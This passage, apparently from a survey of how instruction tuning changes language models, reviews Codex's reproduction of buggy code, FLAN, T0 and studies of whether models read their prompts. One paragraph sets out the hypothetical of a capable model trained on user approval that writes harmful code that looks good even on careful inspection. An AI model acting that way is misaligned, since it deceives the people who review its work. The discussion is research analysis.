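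Newer studies suggest that models often copy particular mistakes rather than make random ones. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, had seven models complete code at places where real projects had once contained bugs. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code there, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. Memorizing the old code in training could explain this as easily as imitating the surrounding file.

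*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested four state-of-the-art models on adapting existing code to a new setting, where parts of it no longer worked. The models frequently overlooked the resulting bugs and reproduced them. This may show a lack of competence rather than misalignment, since the definition of misalignment requires that the model be able to write the correct version. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers would need to give the same buggy prompts to a base model and its tuned version.

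### The frog story under the definition

The definition was written for any generative model, so it should also cover GPT-3's response to the French request for a story about a time-traveling frog. Here, A is the story, and B is the further story requests that GPT-3 produced.

The user's preference is easy to establish. Someone who asks for a story about a frog normally wants the story, though a teacher collecting essay topics might prefer B.

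GPT-3 was probably capable of A, since Barnes lists writing a story among the likely abilities of the largest language models of 2021. One could test this directly by giving GPT-3 a French title and an opening sentence about the frog, then checking whether it writes a story. A second test is whether InstructGPT can write the story. If it can, GPT-3 counts as capable under the fine-tuning criterion, because InstructGPT's tuning was light compared with pretraining.

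The condition about distinguishing situations is much harder to apply. The same sentence can come from a person who wants a story or appear on a web page that lists writing prompts. Suppose a story follows the sentence in 5% of its appearances on the web, while 99% of the people who type it into OpenAI's service want a story. A model that understood French and human wishes perfectly but didn't know where it was being used would still continue the list if it applied the web's frequencies.

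Light fine-tuning can supply that fact, so under a literal reading of the definition, GPT-3 is capable of telling the situations apart. It then counts as misaligned, but this depends on treating newly supplied information as a latent ability. A cleaner test would state in the prompt that a customer has typed the request and is waiting for the story. If GPT-3 still wrote more requests but could answer a question about what the customer wanted, it would meet both of the definition's conditions without any tuning.

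In the bedtime story example from the first section, a model that writes about a heron eating the frog is misaligned only if it can also tell that the parent of a four-year-old wants something calmer; otherwise, the story is a failure of competence.

Single cases like these do not show how often models are misaligned. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models* outlines a benchmark that would run models on a fixed set of instructions, chosen partly to reflect real use. Labelers would mark some interactions as clearly aligned and others as clearly misaligned, and the rest would be ambiguous. The French frog request with no further context might well be one of these. Better labeling methods could reduce the number of ambiguous cases.

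### The dispute over the name

Chen and colleagues defend the term "misalignment" on the grounds that they were looking for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable. More data and parameters help a model that lacks skill, but they also help a model imitate a careless programmer more accurately. If the reported trend is real, developers cannot wait for larger models to solve the problem and have to change what the models learn to do.

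Critics reply that Codex did what it was trained to do. It produces likely continuations, and buggy code is a likely continuation of buggy code. They argue that anyone who understands the training objective could have predicted the result, and that by this standard every base model is misaligned with nearly every user. Words such as "chooses" and "deliberately", which Chen and colleagues put in quotation marks, may also lead readers to imagine that the model has plans of its own.

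Saying that training produced a behavior is a weak defense of it, though. Game-playing systems that exploit a flaw in their scoring rules also do what training rewarded, and researchers readily call them misaligned. Predictability is a weak defense too, since a harmful system could be entirely predictable. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. This definition is broad enough to include base models, since it covers a system that has no aims at all. But his stereotypical bad case, an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, is much more alarming.

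The strongest criticism is that "misalignment" now covers two different problems. A model that gives a programmer a faulty function is unhelpful. Chen and colleagues agree that this behavior is unlikely to cause significant harm in current models, but they warn that a much more capable model trained on user approval might write harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection. Codex copied the quality of its context, whereas the hypothetical model would have learned to win approval, so the buggy-code experiment is poor evidence that the second danger grows with scale. Codex was also easy to redirect, since three correct examples improved its code. A system with a fixed aim of its own might not respond to a new prompt this way.

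The definition can count safe behavior as misaligned. If a user asks for a computer virus and the model refuses, the user prefers A (the virus), the model outputs B (the refusal), and both capability conditions may hold. Kenton and colleagues ask whose wishes an AI should follow, and their candidates include a single person, a company and all of humanity. Chen and colleagues choose the user, which is reasonable for a coding assistant but a poor general standard of safety.

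The experiment supports using "misaligned" to describe a model whose output does not track the user's goal, but not as a measure of danger. The remedies that Chen and colleagues propose also target the model's usual output. Developers could remove buggy code from the training data, or label all the data by quality and then ask for the "high quality" label, much as CTRL's users chose a source code. They could fine-tune on correct programs, although most people find it hard to write code without bugs. They could also use RLHF, with automated tests to help the people who judge the code. RLHF becomes harder to apply when the model is better at the task than its judges.

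## FLAN and zero-shot performance on unseen task types

The remedies OpenAI proposed for Codex mostly concerned code, but a general assistant also has to handle kinds of task that are not in its training data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tested whether instruction tuning on some kinds of task improves performance on others. They made their model, FLAN ("Finetuned Language Net"), by tuning LaMDA-PT, Google's base model with 137 billion parameters, which was pretrained on web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. Tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

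### From dataset to instruction

The researchers collected 62 public datasets instead of writing new tasks, and sorted them into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset, for example, could also supply requests to write a negative movie review.

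One cluster was natural language inference, where a system reads a text and decides whether a second statement follows from it. One item in the ANLI dataset has a short biography of Joey Heindle, a German singer who came fifth in a talent contest although the jury disliked him every week. The statement is "Joey Heindle was highly disliked by people on television", and the label marks it as following from the biography. A FLAN template prints the biography, then "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", then the statement and a question mark. It lists the options "Yes", "It's impossible to say" and "No" below the question, and the model learns to output "Yes".

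The datasets varied enormously in size, so the researchers kept at most 30,000 examples from each. They then sampled dataset i, with nᵢ examples, at the rate

$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, 3000)}$$

A dataset of 250 examples therefore appeared one-twelfth as often as one of 30,000, instead of 1/120 as often.

To test inference, the researchers tuned a copy of LaMDA-PT on other task clusters, leaving out all inference datasets. They tuned another copy without translation to test translation, and did the same for other task types. "FLAN" is therefore a set of models, each tested on a type of task that its tuning data left out. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because the other inference datasets would have taught the same skill. The researchers also left out paraphrase detection when they tested inference, since the two tasks are similar.

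The separation between training and test tasks was still imperfect. One template for BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset, shows a passage, asks "Can we conclude that" and offers yes and no as options. The models tested on inference were trained on reading comprehension, so their training included a very similar task. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective.

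### Results on held-out clusters

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. For this count, the researchers used the template that scored best on a development set, a small group of labeled examples reserved for such choices. The count was 19 in an early version of the paper and rose after they retested FLAN on the TriviaQA questions that OpenAI had used.

GPT-3 and FLAN had different pretraining, so the count does not isolate the effect of tuning. On BoolQ, for example, FLAN scored 80.2% and GPT-3 60.5%, but FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, had scored 81.0% before tuning. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is better. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for translation, which uses BLEU. FLAN's scores are averages over templates.

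| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| ANLI, first round (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 |

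On sentiment, trivia and French, a few worked examples brought the base model, LaMDA-PT, almost exactly to FLAN's level. LaMDA-PT could already do these tasks, so tuning mostly elicited an existing ability and made the examples unnecessary. On the science questions, examples closed only part of the gap, and on inference they did not help. Tuning may have taught the model something on those two task types, or it may have elicited an ability that a few examples could not.

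### Tasks already written as text to complete

FLAN's weakest results were on seven commonsense and coreference datasets. Coreference means working out who or what a word refers to. In Winogrande, for instance, a system has to decide which of two people a sentence is about.

| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, average template | FLAN, best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
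| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| PiQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | 72.5 |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | 71.2 |

Averaged across templates, FLAN beat its base model on only three of the seven tasks, and only StoryCloze improved clearly. The 0.6-point gain on CoPA amounts to less than one of the test's 100 questions, and the PiQA gain is also within sampling error.

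Wei and colleagues point out that five of these datasets (all except CoPA and StoryCloze) are already in the form of the pretraining objective. HellaSwag, for example, gives the start of a passage and four possible endings, and the right answer is the most plausible continuation. An instruction adds almost nothing because a base model already does the task by continuing the text.

In the mixture view, success depends on how much weight a model puts on the right type of document and on the quality of its output within that type. In a completion task, that weight is already close to 1 before tuning, so any improvement has to come from better output. If tuning had improved LaMDA-PT's reasoning or knowledge of the world, its HellaSwag and PiQA scores should have risen too. They stayed about the same, while scores on tasks that need an instruction rose by up to 40 points. This suggests that tuning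 mostly changed the weights the model puts on different types of document.

Results on ReCoRD, a test in which a system fills a gap in a news story with a name, also support this. FLAN scored 20 points lower than its base model, LaMDA-PT. The researchers then tried prompt tuning, which learns ten numerical vectors to place before the input without changing the model's parameters. With a prompt learned from the full training set, FLAN scored 85.1% and LaMDA-PT 84.8%. FLAN could still do the task, but the ordinary templates no longer brought out that ability.

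StoryCloze is harder to explain this way. It also looks like a completion task, since the model must pick the better of two endings to a four-sentence story, yet the score rose by almost 13 points. One possible reason is that the prompt listed the options. The researchers left the list out for the five completion datasets because it lowered FLAN's scores there, but they report no such exception for StoryCloze. A model that sees both endings can compare them directly, so the task becomes answering a question instead of continuing a text. The null result on the completion datasets could also come from a real gain in reasoning canceled by some other loss, although it would be a coincidence for that to happen on several datasets at once.

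### Was the comparison fair?

LaMDA-PT and FLAN received different prompts. For an inference item, LaMDA-PT's prompt used the GPT-3 format, which is the first text followed by the word "question", the second text, "true, false, or neither?" and finally "answer:". FLAN's prompt labeled the two texts as premise and hypothesis and included a question about whether one entails the other, worded as one might ask a person.

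Giving both models FLAN's instructions would have made the comparison worse, because Wei and colleagues report that LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most generation tasks with such prompts. They therefore gave it prompts that OpenAI had refined for GPT-3, which suit a base model much better. But nobody adjusted these prompts for LaMDA-PT, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. FLAN's headline count also benefited from using the best of up to ten templates. The gain was large on CB, an inference dataset with only 56 test items, where FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates but reached 83.9% with the best one.

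The list of options gave FLAN a further advantage. For the base model, the researchers used rank classification, which picks the permitted answer with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.3 and "yes" 0.2, with another 0.3 split between "yeah" and "certainly". A positive answer is more likely overall, but the method records "no". A list of options shows the model which words are permitted. This probably made little difference to inference items in the GPT-3 format, since that prompt already includes the three answers, but it could explain a good part of the jump on multiple-choice science questions.

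Rank classification also means that many of the base model's scores do not depend on generated text. LaMDA-PT could not lose points on those datasets by writing another exercise, because the software only compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Its low scores there show that the prompt did not make the right answer more probable than the wrong ones, a subtler failure than GPT-3's lists of story requests.

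Prompt tuning is a fairer test of the base model because it searches for a good prompt automatically. When both models had prompts learned from the full training data, FLAN still did better on all eight datasets tested, by 9.7 points on RTE and 19.1 on WiC, a test of word meanings, so poor wording doesn't fully explain the gap. On RTE, however, LaMDA-PT, the base model, scored 82.0% with a learned prompt, while FLAN averaged 78.3% zero-shot. A suitable prompt could therefore bring out much of the inference ability in the base model, although a prompt fitted to about two thousand labeled examples also carries information about the task.

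A later project, *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), tuned OPT, Meta's family of base models, on about 1,500 tasks and tested the base and tuned versions with both styles of prompt. The researchers first used the prompts released with OPT, which came from GPT-3 and which people had refined for performance. They then used PromptSource, a public collection of prompts by many contributors, and averaged accuracy over each task's prompts. These are the zero-shot accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter versions.

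| Dataset | OPT, GPT-3-style prompt | OPT-IML, GPT-3-style prompt | OPT, PromptSource | OPT-IML, PromptSource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 73.7 | 73.0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| StoryCloze | 82.9 | 83.3 | 57.0 | 95.0 |
| RTE | 60.3 | 84.8 | 54.0 | 73.4 |
| CB | 46.4 | 69.6 | 38.9 | 56.4 |

The Winogrande row repeats FLAN's null result, which is easy to miss. With PromptSource prompts, tuning seems to help by 6.5 points, but the tuned model still scores far below the untuned model with a suitable prompt. Iyer and colleagues suggest that tuning may help on such tasks by making the model more robust to imperfect prompts. On the inference datasets, RTE and CB, tuning raised both scores by more than 20 points even with the GPT-3-style prompts, so FLAN's inference gains were probably not an artifact of an unlucky prompt. StoryCloze is again the exception among completion tasks, but only with the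 PromptSource prompts.

### What mattered in the training data

Wei and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method. In one, they held out the inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (questions with no passage to consult) clusters, then tuned on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference. It had not leveled off at seven clusters. Because they added the clusters in a fixed order, starting with those that had the most datasets, the experiment doesn't show which cluster helped most.

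Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved held-out performance by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made very little difference, and none with four datasets per cluster. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten templates to keep the model from depending on particular wordings. The variety of tasks, rather than of wordings, seems to have helped the model with new tasks.

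Another ablation tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. One model trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another trained with the task and dataset names before each input. The table shows average scores on held-out clusters.

| Training prompt | Test prompt | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
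|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Removing the instructions lowered the average score by 18 points, and replacing them with names lowered it by about 8. The only score above FLAN's, 60.2 on inference, comes from a lucky result on the 56 items of CB. If that model had scored FLAN's average on CB, its inference score would have been 56.2, the same as FLAN's.

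Training on instructions therefore helps a model follow them later. But the model tuned on inputs without instructions still reached 15.0 BLEU on translation when given plain instructions, although its tuning data included no translation. Even without instructions, practice at producing an answer after an input seems to have moved the model somewhat from continuing text toward performing tasks.

### Harm to small models, and its revision

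The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved all five on the tasks they had trained on. On held-out tasks, it helped the two largest and made the three smallest worse.

Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general. The change in prompts could also be responsible. If the untuned small models were given the GPT-3-style prompts that the researchers used for their baselines elsewhere, tuning had to make up for the loss of a familiar format before it could show any gain. The result also comes from a single choice of held-out clusters, and the researchers write that ideally they would have averaged over several.

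Later work makes a general threshold at 8 billion parameters unlikely. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger successor to FLAN's data, with over 1,800 tasks. They tuned five sizes of T5, an older Google model, on random subsets ranging from 8 tasks to the full set. Four of the sizes have fewer than 8 billion parameters. Held-out performance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, kept rising with the number of tasks at every size except the smallest, T5-Small, which peaked early.

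With up to 1,800 training tasks, scores on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the decline was smaller and later in larger models. If 40 tasks had filled a small model's capacity, 1,800 should have done far more damage than this. Tasks do appear to compete for capacity, but scores fell on tasks the model had trained on, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern in FLAN.

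The composition of the data also mattered when model size was fixed. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model scored 41.4% on MMLU after tuning on the original FLAN data and 50.3% after tuning on the new collection. Removing tasks that swap input and output from the new collection lowered the score to 41.7%. Mixing some few-shot prompts into the training data also improved zero-shot scores.

These comparisons are between tuned models, so they do not show how much each size gained over its own base. T5 also differs from LaMDA-PT in architecture and pretraining. Still, T0, an 11-billion-parameter model built on T5, had already improved on held-out tasks in 2021. The safest reading of FLAN's result is only that its recipe harmed the small models it was used on.

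### What the models wrote

Most of FLAN's scores come from short answers, but the appendices include some free text. When instructed to translate "The dog runs." into French, LaMDA-PT instead extended the sentence to "The dog runs after the cat", much as GPT-3 did with French passages.

FLAN handled several small editing requests. Given a sentence about John reading the FLAN paper, it put the sentence into the past tense and then into the passive. When asked to change the verb to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky, it wrote that Chomsky was eating the paper. It also wrote a story about a carrot. The researchers chose this story as the most probable of sixteen attempts with a minimum length. The paper presents these outputs as examples and reports no success rate for them.

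FLAN also failed to return the second word of a sentence, a kind of task that GPT-2 had failed in the Turking Test. When told to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question into Danish instead. In another example, it did answer a question in another language when told to.

The Danish output is a different kind of error from the dog and the cat, because FLAN treated the prompt as a request but carried out the wrong task. Translation was among the clusters in FLAN's training data, and its templates named a target language just as this prompt did. If the copy of FLAN in the example had trained on that cluster, tuning may have made translation the most likely reading of any request that mentions a language. FLAN's datasets could not have corrected this, since each item had one right answer and an instruction, usually a single sentence, that named the task. The model therefore got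 hardly any practice at working out what a person meant beyond recognizing a stated task.

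## T0 and the question whether it reads its prompts

A model can score well on a task while using little of the instruction that describes it, because the prompt's layout may already show what kind of answer fits. Some of the most direct tests of this possibility used T0, a model from the same period as FLAN. Sanh, Webson and colleagues built T0 for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) to see whether training on many tasks, each worded as a request, would let a fairly small model perform new ones.

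### Prompts from a public call

The work was part of BigScience, an open research project with about 600 members. The team asked the research community for prompts, and 36 people at 24 institutions contributed. Prompts had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but otherwise the team encouraged variety. The full collection has 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, or almost 12 per dataset. In one prompt, an administrator of the question site Quora wants to know whether to merge two posts, which they can do if the questions are the same. The contributor added this reason for comparing the questions, since the dataset only records whether they are duplicates.

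Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on 39 datasets and held out four types of task: natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word means the same thing in two sentences). They chose inference partly because most people can judge without training whether one sentence follows from another. They tested a single model on all four types, whereas FLAN was a set of models with different held-out tasks. They also trained T0 on paraphrase detection, which Wei and colleagues left out of FLAN's training when they tested it on inference. In defense of including it, one of the T0 researchers read through two inference datasets and found almost no pairs where the second sentence both followed from the first and paraphrased it.

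T0 has 11 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned from T5+LM, a version of T5 that had learned to fill gaps in web text and then trained on another 100 billion tokens as an ordinary language model. Both models were tested on the same prompts. The table gives their median accuracy, in percent, across all the prompts for each dataset.

| Dataset | Random guessing | T5+LM | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 50 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
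| CB (inference) | 33 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, first round (inference) | 33 | 32.9 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, second round | 33 | 32.9 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, third round | 33 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| COPA (completion) | 50 | 55.0 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 60.5 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50 | 50.2 | 57.2 |

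T0 beat its untuned counterpart on all eleven datasets. It also matched or beat GPT-3 on all but HellaSwag and Winogrande, with about one-sixteenth as many parameters. When the researchers removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, so even a tuned model can do worse with an instruction when the task is already to complete a text. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

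But T5+LM is a poor stand-in for base models such as GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 6.2% right, compared with 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. Sanh and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen much of the test text in training, but a gap this large suggests that T5+LM was also bad at continuing text. The improvement from T5+LM to T0 may therefore overstate what the same tuning would add to a stronger base model.

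Training on more varied prompts helped, though the first prompt per dataset accounted for most of the performance. A model trained with one prompt per dataset already reached 79.2% on RTE and 93.0% on StoryCloze. Increasing this to an average of 5.7 prompts raised the median score on eight of the eleven datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question to fit an answer, then raised the median on nine.

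The effect of more datasets is less clear. The paper's text reports that medians rose on all five inference datasets when the researchers added ten training datasets to make a variant called T0+. But its full results show that medians fell on three of the five, including RTE, where the median dropped from 81.2% to 65.0%. T0++, which was trained on 55 datasets, reached 84.8% on RTE.

### Unequal terms with GPT-3

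For each dataset, GPT-3's published score came from a single prompt, which Sanh and colleagues believe was the best that OpenAI found by trial and error. T0's score was a median over prompts that nobody had selected for performance. To test the effect of this difference, Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with T0's ten prompts. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the one prompt that was identical to OpenAI's, below the published 63.5%. Its median score with the other nine was 53.0%, close to guessing. T0's lead on RTE is about 18 points over GPT-3's published score and 28 over its median on the other nine prompts.

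Using the median therefore put T0 at a disadvantage. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so T0, unlike GPT-3, had been trained on prompts in that style.

The two models also differ in architecture. GPT-3 treats a prompt and its output as one sequence, with no boundary between them unless the prompt includes a separator. T0 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one network (the encoder) processes the prompt and another (the decoder) writes the output. During tuning, T0 learned to produce only the target text. Because the architecture separates the prompt from the output, T0 does not need a chat template to mark the boundary.

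This boundary is not enough to make a model respond well, since T5+LM has it too and scored near chance on most datasets. A decoder can still continue the input instead of answering it. The boundary is not necessary either, because FLAN improved on held-out tasks with an architecture like GPT-3's. But T0 and GPT-3 differ in architecture, pretraining and tuning, so we cannot tell from the nine wins how much each difference contributed.

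### What rank classification leaves out

Each of the eleven datasets offers a fixed set of answers, and the researchers scored T0 by rank classification, in which software picks the most probable permitted answer, as it did for FLAN's base model. For a prompt x and a set of options O, where option o consists of the tokens o₁, o₂ and so on, the choice is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{o \in O} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

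Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.008 and "yes" 0.002, with the remaining 0.99 going to text that extends the prompt, such as another exercise. The software records "no", as it would for a model that gave "no" 0.8 and "yes" 0.2. If "no" is correct, both models get full marks, although the first would answer "yes" or "no" only once in a hundred attempts and the second every time.

The mixture view explains why. Let w be the weight a model puts on documents where an answer follows the prompt, a(o) the probability of option o in those documents, and b(o) its probability in all others. Then

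$$p(o \mid x) = w\,a(o) + (1-w)\,b(o)$$

If b(o) is zero for every option, w multiplies all the options equally and cancels out of the comparison. The score then depends only on what the model would answer if it answered, not on whether it would answer at all, which is the difference between continuing a prompt and responding to it.

In practice b(o) is not zero, because words like "yes" appear in all sorts of text. If a("no") stays at 0.8, a("yes") at 0.2 and w at 0.01, but b("yes") is 0.010 and b("no") is 0.002, the totals are 0.0119 for "yes" and 0.0100 for "no", so the software records the wrong answer. Raising w to 0.9 corrects the error without changing a(o). A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the ability or that it puts little weight on answering. T5+LM's scores near chance fit either explanation, and T0's high scores do not prove that it would answer in free text.

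A few printed outputs suggest that T0++ would attempt the task it was given. It falsely answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and when asked whether vaccines cause autism. Given "This man works as a" to complete, it wrote "Architect", and for a woman it wrote "Nanny".

### Instructions for the wrong task

Sanh and colleagues claim only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks and that this training generalizes. They take no position on why prompts help. The leading hypothesis at the time was that models learn to understand prompts as instructions. Albert Webson, one of the paper's lead authors, was already testing that hypothesis with Ellie Pavlick.

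In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick wrote over 30 prompt templates for natural language inference and tested them mainly on RTE. Some described the task properly, for example by putting "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Others asked for a different task, inserted an irrelevant remark or added no words. Webson and Pavlick reasoned that a model that uses instructions as people do should do better with the proper ones. The table shows whether zero-shot accuracy was significantly higher with proper instructions than with each alternative.

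| Alternative | Example of added text | T0, 3 billion parameters | T0, 11 billion | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | No | No | Yes |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No added words | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sensitivity to the instruction increased with model size and with the number of training datasets. But even T0++ did surprisingly well with some of the wrong prompts. It scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the prompt had a remark about the inflections of Middle English between the two sentences.

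Webson and Pavlick also trained the smaller models on labeled examples of the task and put such examples in GPT-3's prompt. With 16 examples, GPT-3 did no better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. The 11-billion-parameter T5 without instruction tuning distinguished proper instructions from both kinds of misleading ones, while T0 and T0++ each distinguished them from only one kind. By this measure, instruction tuning made the model less sensitive to what the instruction meant. But the examples also reveal the task, so the zero-shot results are a better test of whether a model uses the instruction.

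The answer words mattered more than the instructions. ALBERT, a small model without instruction tuning, was trained on 32 examples to predict "yes" if one sentence followed from another and "no" if it didn't. Its median accuracy was 22 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped in training. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog". The models were therefore sensitive to the meaning of some words in the prompt, but often not to the meaning of the instructions.

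Webson and Pavlick point out that if T0++ ignored instructions altogether, the type of template would make no difference, but it did. T0++ may instead have been unable to do the requested task. This is a serious possibility for the grammar prompt, because none of the model's training datasets was about grammar. It may have identified the request correctly and fallen back on something it could do.

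### The same prompts given to people

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. They wrote that it was hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with the remark about Middle English. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this assumption on Mechanical Turk workers. They received 597 responses and excluded 93 from people who finished too quickly. Each remaining participant's first question counted as the test, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items.

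The new experiment also fixed a weakness of the old one. If a prompt asks for a paraphrase judgment and the right answer is the same for inference, the model's answer doesn't show which task it performed. Webson and colleagues therefore chose sentence pairs for the misleading prompts so that the prompted task and inference always had opposite answers. In one pair, the passage says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the prompt asks whether it shares many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The right answer is yes for shared words and no for inference.

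People generally followed the misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5, a T5 model instruction-tuned on a larger set of tasks, tended to do inference whatever the instruction said. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0 on inference because they judged meaning instead. T0++ scored 1 and Flan-T5 scored 0.6. T0++ had trained on three paraphrase datasets and no inference datasets, so it's harder to attribute its score to an inability to do the requested task. It could still have been judging paraphrases by a loose standard that led it to say "yes" whenever the second sentence repeated part of the first.

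The irrelevant prompts gave the opposite of the result Webson and Pavlick had expected. With the Middle English remark, people scored 0.79 on inference and T0++ scored 0.83. These pairs were easier than typical RTE items, but the result shows that people also do inference after an irrelevant remark. The layout helps explain this, because the irrelevant templates put the second sentence in quotation marks and add a question mark after it, so a reader can take it as a question about whether that sentence is true.

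In the notation of the first section, the layout and the instruction are both evidence about the reading r:

$$P(r \mid x) \propto P(r \mid \text{layout})\, P(\text{instruction} \mid r, \text{layout})$$

Suppose the layout favors inference over grammar by 20 to 1 (all numbers here are invented). An irrelevant remark favors neither, so inference remains the best reading. For a person, a question about grammar might favor grammar by 1,000 to 1, so the person judges grammar. If the question favors grammar by only 5 to 1 for a model, inference is still favored by 4 to 1. Such a model uses the instruction but gives it too little weight, which would fit both T0++'s sensitivity to template types and its high scores with wrong instructions.

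People don't always follow instructions literally either. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave students 32 items in a row. One student was asked whether sentences were grammatical and received no feedback. All the sentences were grammatical, so the student decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement" and answered accordingly. Another was asked to identify paraphrases but received feedback based on inference, and soon worked out the real task. Both students reinterpreted their instructions when the evidence suggested that the experimenter wanted something else. T0++ had no such evidence in the zero-shot tests, so its bias toward inference cannot have come from the same process.

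### Larger and later models

GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern than the other models. It followed misleading instructions more often, though its results varied a lot between prompts, and on the same-meaning prompt it scored 1 on inference, like T0++. GPT-3.5 fell between GPT-4 and the T5 models. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better tuning data and RLHF may all have contributed, but OpenAI had published too little about the models to tell. The GPT models also received an extra message telling them to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the researchers scored the models' generated text instead of using rank classification.

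All four models in this comparison were instruction-tuned. Webson and colleagues chose such models because an untuned one may respond to a bare question with a blank line or a joke. That was sensible for a comparison with people, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether tuning improved a model's reading of instructions. The 2021 experiment with T5 and T0 pairs a base model with its tuned version, but those models had labeled examples to learn from.

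Models from 2026 can still respond strongly to text that has nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write system prompts (text placed ahead of the user's question) about unrelated personas, rituals or styles. They filtered out any that mentioned the task and used the best of the rest as starting points for new ones. With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompting methods and 68.0% for prompts that software had optimized for each benchmark. On a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the unrelated prompts scored 42.7%, slightly below the best standard method.

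In this experiment, unlike the misleading-prompt test, the user's question stayed in the input, so the model could identify the task without the system prompt. The unrelated prompts also included an instruction to answer that question directly. The search kept the best of roughly a hundred candidates, whereas Webson and Pavlick wrote their prompts before testing any. The results show that irrelevant wording can change accuracy, but they don't show that the models misread what the user asked.

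In a test closer to the question of obedience, Batorski and colleagues tried to make models choose the first option in multiple-choice tests. Prompts about coming first shifted the answers further than the plain command "Always pick the first answer", which weakens the idea that later models simply do what the instruction says. But the user had asked for the correct answer, so a model that resisted the command may have been prioritizing that request.

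## InstructGPT and the preference for a smaller model

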